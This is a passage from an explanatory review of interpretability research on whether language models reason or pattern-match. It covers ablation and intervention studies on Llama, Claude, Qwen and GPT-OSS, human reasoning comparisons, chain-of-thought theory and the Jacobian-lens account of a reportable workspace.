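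A different set of heads in the same study provides better evidence. Pinier and colleagues chose these heads because their activity reflected the abstract pattern whether the items were English words, German words or symbols, without considering whether the heads helped the model answer. Removing them lowered accuracy by up to 21 points more than removing random heads, so representations that ignore content seem to contribute to the answer. They aren't sufficient, however, because when the team removed 130 other heads from Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy fell by 5.5 points even though a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the model's activity.

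### Why some models learn rules and others don't

Zhao and colleagues found that small models trained on two letter operations couldn't combine them freely, whereas Llama-3.1 70B can apply a rule to fragments it has never seen together. The variety of the training data may explain much of this difference. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models the size of GPT-2 Small from scratch on the ABA and ABB task and varied the data. To check for abstract labels, they took the activity $z$ at the third item of an example and swapped its role:

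$$z \leftarrow z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B$$

where $\hat{e}_A$ and $\hat{e}_B$ are the average activity at that position for each role. They then counted how often the model switched to the answer that the other rule required.

With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, the models solved new problems but switched only 5 per cent of the time, which suggests that they had found a method that did not use abstract labels. They switched 95 per cent of the time with ten rules and the same vocabulary, and close to 100 per cent of the time with two rules and a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens.

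The difference also affected behaviour. In one version of the training data, each token appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a model could succeed by learning each token's role. Li and Webb reversed the roles in the test. Models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while models with larger vocabularies still applied the rule correctly.

These results suggest that narrow training, more than a limit of neural networks, explains the failures in Zhao and colleagues' toy language. Even some of Li and Webb's small-vocabulary models developed abstract labels after much longer training. Similarly, the network trained on modular addition first memorised its examples and later learned a general method. Commercial models train on far more varied text, which should favour internal structure. But some subjects have little variety even in a huge collection of text, and a model may still rely on shortcuts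 for those subjects.

The small models reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found. They labelled items similarly, but they applied the rule by gradually rotating the activity at the last position and didn't develop the other two kinds of head. Two models can therefore carry out the same rule differently, so findings from small models don't necessarily apply to large ones.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

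A model can predict something well without having learned the mechanism behind it. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses their work to distinguish a geometric fit, which predicts what happens next, from a mechanism, which explains why it happens.

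Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which of these a transformer learns. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples, because the force can be calculated from quantities it would already be tracking.

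The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the predictions for five samples of solar systems. The correct law is

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each sample, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a simple method had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time, so the test itself was fair.

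Vafa and colleagues also gave a smaller version of the test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial reasoning models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to fill in the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. This is weaker evidence, because the models weren't told that the numbers were forces, so a model could know Newton's law and fail to recognise that it applied.

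The orbit experiment shows that a model can predict something well without having learned how it works, which rules out one argument for internal structure. It weakens the argument from the Dallas example much less, because there the evidence is that changing an intermediate step produced the expected answer.

The model also had little need to learn about gravity to predict its training data. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict it. Orbits were also ellipses in a second version with two bodies of similar mass, and the result was the same. This fits Li and Webb's finding that models can use a simpler method when it works on all their training data. The experiment doesn't show whether a transformer would learn the law of gravity from systems in which planets pull each other off their ellipses.

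The same team's work on Othello suggests that a model's internal board may be incomplete. They gave board positions random labels of 0 or 1, trained models on a few labelled games, and checked how the models labelled other sequences of moves. A model that used the board should treat two sequences alike if they lead to the same position, and should usually tell different positions apart. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect, although 99.9 per cent of its top predicted moves were legal. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such models often recover only as much of the board as they need to find a legal move.

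Their own results also contain evidence for the other side. The transformer trained on Othello judged whether black or white had more discs on the board with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for one without that training. Learning to predict moves had clearly taught it something reusable about the board. But the same training lowered its score for telling boards apart, from 0.84 to 0.62, so the two measures of what it had learned give conflicting results.

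### Solving problems that nobody had solved

The strongest models of 2026 can solve open problems in research mathematics. If nobody knew the answer, a model can't have copied it from its training data. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of pattern matching, in which a model looks up stored answers. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a model recognises a familiar type of problem and applies a familiar method, since many proofs combine known techniques. A problem may also count as open only because nobody has noticed an old solution.

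Experts or a proof assistant must also check the proof. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. A proof that passes the program's check establishes the formal statement, but a person must still confirm that this statement matches the original problem.

Reliable checking gives sceptics an objection, because a system can find a proof by making a huge number of attempts and keeping the one that passes. Suppose a proof needs 30 steps, and a model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A single attempt succeeds with probability

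$$p = 0.8^{30} \approx 0.0012$$

or about once in 800 tries. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, which for 5,000 attempts is about 99.8 per cent. The system would almost always deliver a proof, even though the model behind it almost always fails. A person who asked that model for one proof, with no checker, would have a very different experience.

The objection shows that solving a problem is poor evidence of reliability, but not that the model contributes nothing. If the model got each step right only 10 per cent of the time, its chance of completing a 30-step proof would be $10^{-30}$, and no realistic number of attempts would be enough. A checker can only reject bad steps, so success depends mostly on the model proposing steps that are usually right. Mathematicians also try many ideas that fail, even though they understand the subject.

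A model might make good proposals because it represents the mathematical objects and works out what follows from them, or because it has seen so many proofs that it recognises which move usually comes next. The finished proof looks the same in both cases. Counting the failed attempts would help separate the model's contribution from the search's. An intervention like the Texas swap, made while a model works on a proof, would test whether the model's intermediate results cause the next step.

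## The case that pattern matching and reasoning are not opposites

Some researchers think reasoning may be built from pattern matching, in people as well as in language models. A mathematician who recognises which move usually comes next in a proof is using a pattern, but we would still say she is reasoning. Each small step can be a matched pattern, and the steps can still combine into a computation that gives the right answer.

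If pattern matching and reasoning are not opposites, an error that depends on content doesn't show that reasoning is absent. A model that gets a question about Chicago right and the same question about a painting wrong is sensitive to content, but it may still be computing something. However, this view could explain any result. To avoid that, its supporters need to find matched patterns that combine into a working method, or show that human reasoning goes wrong in the same places for the same reason.

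### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the size of the sum and one for its last digit. On the first path, features for the rough size of the two numbers activate features for a sum of about 92. On the second, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 favours answers that end in 5. Later features combine "about 92" with "ends in 5" to give 95.

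One could call this an algorithm or a pair of heuristics. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if $s$ is the true sum and $\hat{s}$ the estimate, the two paths always give the right answer when

$$|\hat{s} - s| < 5$$

Here 95 is 3 away from the estimate and 85 is 7 away, so the answer is 95. Similar heuristics for 17 × 6 failed on 16 × 6 because their estimate was 9 too high. The method gives the exact answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

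That condition becomes much harder to meet as the numbers grow. An error of 5 is 5 per cent of a sum near 100 but only 0.0005 per cent of a sum near a million, which is no longer a rough estimate. The two paths should therefore fail on long numbers unless the model also has features for the digits in between, whereas schoolbook column addition works at any length.

The schoolbook method also depends on memorised patterns, since a child has to know that 6 and 9 make 15 before carrying the 1. The method is general because of how it arranges those memorised sums. Claude's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is fairly general too. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in texts that contained no sum, including reference lists where the model seemed to work out an article's year from the journal's volume number. A step that works in such different texts fits the definition of structured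 reasoning, even though it is a memorised association.

Nikankin and colleagues were more sceptical in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), an earlier study of similar evidence. They found that arithmetic in several open models depended on a small set of neurons, many of which responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as a result within a certain range. They called the collection a "bag of heuristics". These parts resemble the ones in Claude, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a combination of narrow rules should be called a method.

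When Claude explains its answer to an addition problem as carrying the 1, it is probably repeating what it learned from explanations people wrote. During training, it had to develop its own way of adding.

### Content effects in people

People can also state a rule that their judgements don't follow. Adults who can explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often call 798 odd, and many who correctly call it even still say it is less even than 400. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) use these and similar findings to argue that researchers hold models to a standard that people don't meet.

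The best-known example is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose the cards that could show whether this rule is false: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Most people choose A and 4, or just A, and usually fewer than one in ten get it right.

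In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox kept the form of the puzzle and changed its content. The cards now stood for four drinkers, and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Roughly three-quarters of people correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Some psychologists reply that the two puzzles aren't the same. The drinking rule is about what people are allowed to do, and looking for someone who breaks a rule may be a different task from testing whether a statement is true. But a reasoner that handled every "if P, then Q" by its form alone would solve both, and most people don't.

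Many people who can reason get the card puzzle wrong, so the same kind of error doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason. It doesn't show that a model can reason either, because two systems can make similar mistakes for unrelated reasons.

### The same questions for people and models

Studdiford and Lupyan, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compared people and models directly. They wrote 433 short questions about everyday causes and effects, each with a blank and two options. One question reads, "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali." Turning around doesn't move Chicago, so the answer is "North of". Replacing Chicago with a painting doesn't change the answer.

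They put the questions to 142 people and 46 models. People chose the right option 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, matched people's answers most closely and scored 61 per cent. The table compares people's accuracy with the model's margin, which is its average score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. A negative margin means the model tended to favour the wrong option.

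| Type of question | People's accuracy | Gemma's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Compass directions, distant place | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, nearby object | 58% | −7.3 |
| In front or behind, distant place | 75% | 4.5 |
| In front or behind, nearby object | 67% | 1.3 |
| An action changes an object's state | 92% | 15.7 |
| An action leaves its state unchanged | 79% | 2.7 |

Across all question types, people's accuracy correlated with the model's margin at 0.89. In a second group, people who got a question wrong were much more likely than others to get it wrong when they saw it again, so their errors weren't just guesses.

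Studdiford and Lupyan attribute the Chicago result to the scene each question brings to mind. A city suggests a map, on which north is fixed, while a painting suggests a room, where people think in terms of left and right. This explanation predicts that nearby objects should be easier in questions about front and behind. Studdiford and Lupyan say in their discussion that they were, but their results show the opposite, with 67 per cent for nearby objects and 75 per cent for distant places. Distant places were easier in both cases, so the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.

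Some of the questions are also doubtful. In one sample item, Milwaukee is south of Mark and Mark goes west. The answer key puts him northeast of Milwaukee, but he would be northwest. If people and models both reason correctly on such an item, they can appear to share an error.

Other questions break a convention of ordinary conversation. In one, a drink or dish is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must say whether the drink or dish gets warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", which 79 per cent of people gave for coffee but fewer than 1 per cent gave for stew. Someone who reads about a stew and a stove may reasonably assume that the stove was mentioned for a reason, so this sensitivity to content isn't clearly a mistake.

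The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible for the resemblance. They sometimes call these parts neurons, but they are attention heads. For each question, they wrote three variants that changed the answer, such as replacing "North" with "South", and three that changed only the content, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. They patched each head's activity from a variant into the run on the original question and measured

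$$\Delta = \text{LD}(p) - \text{LD}(p \mid h \leftarrow h')$$

Here $\text{LD}(p)$ is the model's margin on question $p$, and $h \leftarrow h'$ means that head $h$ takes its activity from the variant. Heads counted as content-sensitive if their effect was larger when the content changed, and as abstraction-sensitive if it was larger when the answer changed.

The final step was to set the output of chosen heads to zero. Removing even a few of the most content-sensitive heads made the models' answers less like people's, while removing abstraction-sensitive heads did less damage than removing heads at random. This pattern held across the 15 models analysed, and removing content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more.

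From this, Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that models generalise in human-like ways because they match patterns. The experiment supports that conclusion only moderately. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them disrupts much of the later processing, while the random heads came from all over the model. The measure also partly guarantees the result, because human accuracy varies with content and heads chosen for responding to content are the most likely to track that accuracy. This is clearest in a follow-up with questions that differed only in the object mentioned, where a head that ignored content could explain none of the variation.

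### Models that do better than people

Two stronger models are a problem for this account. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent, well above the human average, and their answers resembled people's less. If human-like errors are the evidence that models reason as people do, there is much less evidence for models that avoid those errors, so the finding may not apply to the strongest models.

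Studdiford and Lupyan reply that they couldn't inspect these models' internal workings. They suggest that later training taught the models to form abstractions better suited to the task, without making their representations more abstract overall. Someone could in principle test this conjecture by running the attention-head experiment on DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, although the model is far larger than Gemma 4 12B.

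One result gives the reply some support. DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains of thought on questions that people more often got wrong, even after the researchers controlled for question type. The model may start with the same tempting answer as people and then correct it, or it may write more only because the wording is ambiguous.

The comparison also mixes two ways of answering. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its working before it answers, whereas the researchers scored the open models on their immediate preference between two options. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that people often see their mistake about the painting when they stop to think. Their evidence is therefore most relevant to quick answers, and we can learn little from it about what a model can do with time to work.

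### Building long solutions from short steps

Writing out its working lets a model combine many small patterns into a long solution. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that pattern recognition and reasoning are two ends of a scale. A task's place on the scale depends on how much earlier text a model needs to choose the next token. The model learns to reason step by step if the last few tokens are enough, but does something closer to recognising the whole problem if it needs a long stretch of text.

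They describe tasks of the first kind with a de Bruijn graph, which has a node for every possible string of $c$ tokens and, from each node, an arrow for every token that could come next. Suppose the only tokens are 0 and 1, and $c$ is 2. The nodes are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Adding 0 to 01 gives 010, whose last two tokens are 10, so an arrow runs from 01 to 10. Adding 1 gives an arrow from 01 to 11. The text 0110 is the path 01 → 11 → 10. With $V$ tokens, the full graph has $V^c$ nodes and $V^{c+1}$ arrows, so this one has 4 nodes and 8 arrows.

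A chain of thought is a path through a graph like this, from a starting node to an answer. For each task, only some arrows are valid steps, and the researchers leave out arrows that would let a path loop.

The advantage is that a few arrows can make up a huge number of paths. Imagine a type of problem with ten stages and three possible states at each stage, where any state can lead to any state at the next stage. There are only 81 arrows but $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ paths. A model that knows every arrow can follow paths that it has never seen. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the expected number of random training examples needed to cover all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of the paths satisfies

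$$P_\epsilon \le \frac{|E|}{\epsilon}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of arrows. A path is covered if each of its arrows appears in at least one example. In the ten-stage problem, 1,620 examples are enough on average to cover 95 per cent of the paths. The bound works because common arrows soon turn up in the examples, while the rare ones that are missing affect few paths.

Transformers trained on artificial data behaved much as the theorem predicts. The number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of arrows. Some models learned more than 95 per cent of the paths after training on as few as one in a hundred billion. The standard was lenient, though, because a path counted as learned if the model gave it more than a tenth of the probability it would have if all paths were equally likely.

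Another experiment suggests that the models learn the steps as surface patterns. The researchers relabelled the tokens using a different fixed code for each block of text. This left the underlying problem unchanged but made the same step look different from block to block. The models needed many more examples, roughly as many as if each relabelled step were a new one. They could recombine the steps they had seen, but didn't discover the simpler structure under the labels.

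The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve equations such as

$$-4(2x + 13) + 10 = -122$$

One version wrote out the current equation after every operation. After "subtract 10 from both sides", for example, it wrote $-4(2x + 13) = -132$, which contains everything needed for the next step. Another version listed only the operations, so it had to work out the current equation from all the earlier text. The first version was more accurate, and when its answer was correct, its steps were more often correct too. The second did no better than a model trained to answer without intermediate steps.

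The ranking reversed when the researchers interfered with the working. They sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides, which a careful solver can undo. When they replaced 30 per cent of operations, the version that wrote out each equation got 190 answers right, compared with 428 for the version that wrote only operations. This fragility is a sign that the working matters, because a mistake in the written steps can carry through to the answer if the model uses them, but has little effect if it barely does. As a compromise, the researchers recommend writing out the equation only every few operations.

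Larger models also seem to rely mostly on recent text. The team restricted Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to seeing only the question and a recent stretch of their own working, less than a tenth of the working's average length. Both models kept at least 90 per cent of their normal accuracy on school maths problems and at least 65 per cent on difficult science questions. Because the question stayed visible, this doesn't show that the recent text contained everything the models needed.

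This study is the clearest demonstration that matched patterns can combine into something more general. But it defines reasoning so loosely that a table listing the next token for every short string would qualify. It will not persuade someone who thinks reasoning requires understanding why each step is valid.

### Symbols inside a network

Tom McCoy's work now supports parts of both earlier positions. In *Embers of Autoregression*, he and his colleagues predicted where models would fail based on what they are trained to do. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found that training produces representations inside the models that behave much like arrangements of symbols.

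A model has to represent the order of words as well as the words themselves. If it simply added the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would get the same total for "dogs chase cats". Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed a solution in 1990. Each word is a filler with its own vector $f$, and each position, such as subject or object, is a role with its own vector $r$. Multiplying every number in $f$ by every number in $r$ gives a grid of numbers that stands for that word in that position. The grids are then added together:

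$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is this multiplication, while $W$ and $b$ reshape the total to fit the network's own vectors.

Nobody builds this formula into a language model, so the team tested whether training leads to something like it. They fitted the formula to the activity of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Then, in every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the input with the ones the formula produced. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

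They also edited one part of the structure at a time. Given $-2 + 3 \times -4$, they subtracted the formula's vector for 3 in that position and added its vector for 8, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34, the correct result. In a sentence about economists and polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90 per cent of the time.

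These edits change the question the model represents, and the model then answers the new question in its usual way. A model that multiplied by heuristics would also give −34. The study is therefore strong evidence that the model represents its input in a structured way, but it doesn't show that the steps from input to answer follow symbolic rules. McCoy and colleagues leave open how the network produces these representations and how later layers use them.

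The structure is also only approximate. In one test, the team trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its full stop. The network reproduced 71 per cent of complex sentences exactly from GPT-OSS's own vectors, and 96 per cent from the formula's versions, even though it had never been trained on the formula's versions. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's vectors contain the same structure with noise added. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found that the formula accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the vectors of three language models, so a good deal of it may not be symbolic. McCoy and colleagues suggest that some of the remainder may be useful, perhaps for handling the parts of language that don't follow neat rules.

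According to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares how models grasp symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, whose dots look like little up close but form patterns from further away. The comparison fits the argument that reasoning can be made of smaller patterns, but the experiments didn't test whether many small patterns produce the structure.

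McCoy's two lines of work appear to conflict, since a model with symbolic structure should handle a rare cipher as well as a common one. He and his colleagues consider a closely related question, why networks that represent words and positions as separate parts still often fail when a familiar word appears in a new position. They suggest that a network may develop this structure only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early system that stores one vector per word. Its vectors roughly satisfy "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen", but if "queen" had never appeared in the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place.

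On this account, a model could have orderly representations of common material and poor ones of rare material, which would fit the cipher results. The evidence so far doesn't test this possibility. McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations of word and position when fitting their formula, and it still predicted GPT-OSS's vectors for those combinations on every task except arithmetic. But the same combinations may have appeared many times in the model's training data.

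## Whether deliberate reasoning uses separate internal machinery

A single model can have more than one route to an answer. The small network trained on modular addition held memorised sums and a general method at the same time, and Claude's graph for the Dallas question showed a shortcut alongside the two-step path through Texas. If large models generally work like this, they may match patterns on one task and reason on another. The useful question is then which route a model uses for a given task.

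The three positions lead to different expectations. If models mainly match patterns, recalling a fact and appearing to reason should depend on much the same processing. If models reason with internal structure, researchers should find intermediate results that a model reuses across many different questions. If reasoning itself consists of matched patterns, pattern matching and reasoning may overlap so much that researchers can't damage one without damaging the other.

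### Disabling recall and reasoning separately

The most direct test is to disable whatever seems responsible for recall and see whether the model can still reason, then disable whatever seems responsible for reasoning and see whether it can still recall. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers.

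They wrote 30 prompts to test recall and 30 to test reasoning. A typical recall prompt asked for the capital of France. A typical reasoning prompt stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. Other reasoning prompts were linguistics puzzles, where the model had to work out the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences. The team looked for layers, attention heads and neurons that behaved differently on the two kinds of prompt, and then disabled them.

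| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall parts | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning parts | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts, same number | −2% | −2% |

This is the pattern we would expect from two separate routes, but the evidence is thin. There were only 30 prompts of each kind, so even the larger effects come to four or five prompts. The question about Paris is a poor test of reasoning because it contains the word "Europe", which the model could copy. It is also nearly three times as long as the question about the capital. About 74 per cent of the attention heads counted as specialised, which suggests that the measure picked up any difference between the two kinds of prompt, including length.

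The results don't fit the paper's abstract very well either. It says that deeper layers support reasoning in three families of models. But when Fartale and colleagues repeated the analysis on different subsets of the prompts, only layers 1, 2 and 18 consistently favoured reasoning, and the first two are close to the input. They describe experiments only on Qwen and list the other families as future work.

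A better test would keep the information the same and change only what the model has to do with it.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They took the idea from global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's 1980s account of human consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised brain systems work in parallel, outside awareness, and information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared workspace that the other systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences.

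People can usually put a thought into words if it is consciously accessible. The team therefore searched Claude for activity that could lead it to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts by calculating this for each layer $\ell$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

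Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the residual stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian matrix, a table of derivatives that shows how much each number in the final vector would change in response to a small change in each number in the earlier one. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over token positions and 1,000 passages of ordinary text.

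The averaging matters because the same activity has different effects in different contexts. Activity that represents a spider makes "8" more likely in a question about legs, and might make "screamed" more likely in a horror story. A derivative from one prompt would mix such effects with the general tendency to make the model output "spider". Averaging over a thousand unrelated passages mostly cancels out the context-specific effects and leaves the general tendency.

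To read a layer, researchers multiply its activity by $J_\ell$ and convert the result into a score for every token, as the model does after its last layer. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones this activity tends to make the model say. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though Claude wrote neither.

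Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in this system. J-space is the part of the model's activity that a few of these directions can capture, usually no more than 25 at once. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer. The same neurons carry J-space activity and all other activity, so J-space is not a separate place in the network.

An older method, the tuned lens, trains a converter at each layer to predict the model's next token. It predicts better than the Jacobian lens at every layer, but it often shows the answer without the intermediate steps. On two-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the hidden step disturbed the output about twice as much as ablating the tuned lens's direction. As Tiwari and colleagues found with probes for truth, the activity that best predicts an answer does not necessarily produce it.

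### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. It could do this by identifying the animal as a spider and then recalling how many legs spiders have. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To find out whether Claude used this step, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant". They measured how strongly each of the two directions was present, exchanged the two strengths and left the rest of the activity alone:

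$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

$V$ contains the two directions, $c$ contains their strengths, and $\sigma$ swaps those strengths. If "spider" had a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, the swap would give "spider" 1 and "ant" 5. After the swap, Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

The spider direction might have contained some of the answer "8", so swapping it could have changed the answer directly. To check, the team swapped the answers instead. Swapping the hidden step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers, so Claude seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8".

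This experiment resembles the change from Texas to California in the Dallas question, but it doesn't need a transcoder, so the team could easily repeat it. They wrote 50 two-step questions and replaced each hidden step with a random alternative of the same type. The answer that matched the replacement ranked first in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Lindsey and colleagues could say only that Claude sometimes reasons in two internal steps. These figures suggest that it often does, at least on short factual questions written to need two steps. The failed swaps are hard to interpret, because the model may not have used the step or the lens may have captured it poorly.

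A stricter experiment tested whether J-space matters more than the rest of the activity. For each of 90 two-step questions, the team built a representation of the hidden step without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over other prompts that implied the same concept. They split this representation into a J-space part, which accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, and the remainder.

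| What the team swapped | New answer came top |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space held fixed | 6% |

In the last row, the researchers kept the J-space activity for the hidden step at its normal strength throughout. Otherwise, later layers could recover the new concept from the remainder and write it into J-space, which seems to be how the remainder had most of its effect. But the 6 per cent figure may also be low because holding J-space fixed kept the original concept there, where it continued to support the original answer. The result therefore shows that the remainder rarely overrides J-space, but not that it could never lead to an answer by itself.

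Arithmetic gives the clearest example of steps that work in order. When Opus 4.5 was asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 appeared at successively later layers. In Sonnet 4.5, on the same problem, replacing 42 with 63 produced 70, which is 63 + 7, while replacing 21 with 63 produced 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers because different operations remained. Replacing a separate step for "doubled" with "tripled" gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

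Retrieving the nearest stored answer would not explain an answer of 133. But swapping the 4 or the 17 in J-space had almost no effect, which suggests that Claude did the first addition outside it.

### One country, many questions

A shared workspace should let many processes use the same information. Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes four prompts about France. The team made the same edit for each prompt, replacing "France" with "China" in J-space, and Claude answered with China's capital, language, continent and currency. If Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, that edit could not have changed all four answers.

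The swap worked less reliably across the full set of trials, in which Gurnee and colleagues tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. It gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words, with months and animals in between.

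Swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in J-space. Claude may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them in a form that doesn't match the directions for words such as "three". The result supports a shared representation of countries, but it doesn't show that Claude represents every subject this way.

### Using a fact without being able to report it

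These swaps show that J-space can carry steps in reasoning, but two routes would also require tasks that use the same information without J-space. To look for them, the team gave Claude eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. They asked several questions about each one and swapped the name of the language in J-space across the words of the question. For a passage in Spanish, the results were:

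| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say hello in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

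The word "Spanish" appeared in J-space about equally often in all these tasks, but it affected only the answers that named the language or used it to work out something else. A monitor that read only J-space would have shown no difference between the tasks.

One weakness is that the swap left the passage unchanged, so Claude could continue in Spanish by matching the language of the preceding words. Those words were also available when it named the language, but it gave the swapped answer. The two tasks therefore seem to draw on different sources, although continuing a passage may just give the model more clues.

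A second experiment doesn't have this problem, because the swap covered every position. The team showed Claude passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue them. To break its own lines in the right place, Claude has to track how many characters a line contains. It did so, but no numbers appeared in J-space. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

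When the team asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in J-space. In one example Claude answered 46, and after the swap it answered 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, Claude answered F, for "forty-six", and after the swap it answered S. Numbers appeared in J-space at more positions for this question than for the first, although Claude never wrote a number in its answer. The pattern was similar across 11 passages.

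Claude thus seems to keep the count in a form good enough for breaking lines, and to put it into J-space when a question requires something else. This is the strongest evidence for two routes, since the same information leads to different behaviour depending on the task.

The two forms can even conflict. The researchers showed Claude JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. The word "python" became much more active in J-space. A probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, responded strongly to real Python but hardly changed in response to this instruction. The instruction had put the idea of Python into J-space while barely changing how Claude represented the code outside it.

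### Automatic processing can still be computation

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't need J-space "automatic", but the line-breaking experiment shows that these tasks can involve more than pattern matching. Text can contain any words in any order, so Claude can't work out where to end a new line by recalling a stored passage. It has to keep a running count, which determines where it breaks the line. Line breaking therefore seems to fit the definition of structured reasoning, even though it bypasses J-space.

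The reverse also holds. Claude probably learned both steps of the spider question as associations, linking webs to spiders and spiders to eight legs. J-space passes the result of the first association to the second. Supporters of the third position would expect this.

J-space therefore separates information that the model can report and use in new ways from information that serves a particular practised task. An automatic skill can be accurate, like a cashier's mental arithmetic, or unreliable, like a habit that no longer fits the situation.

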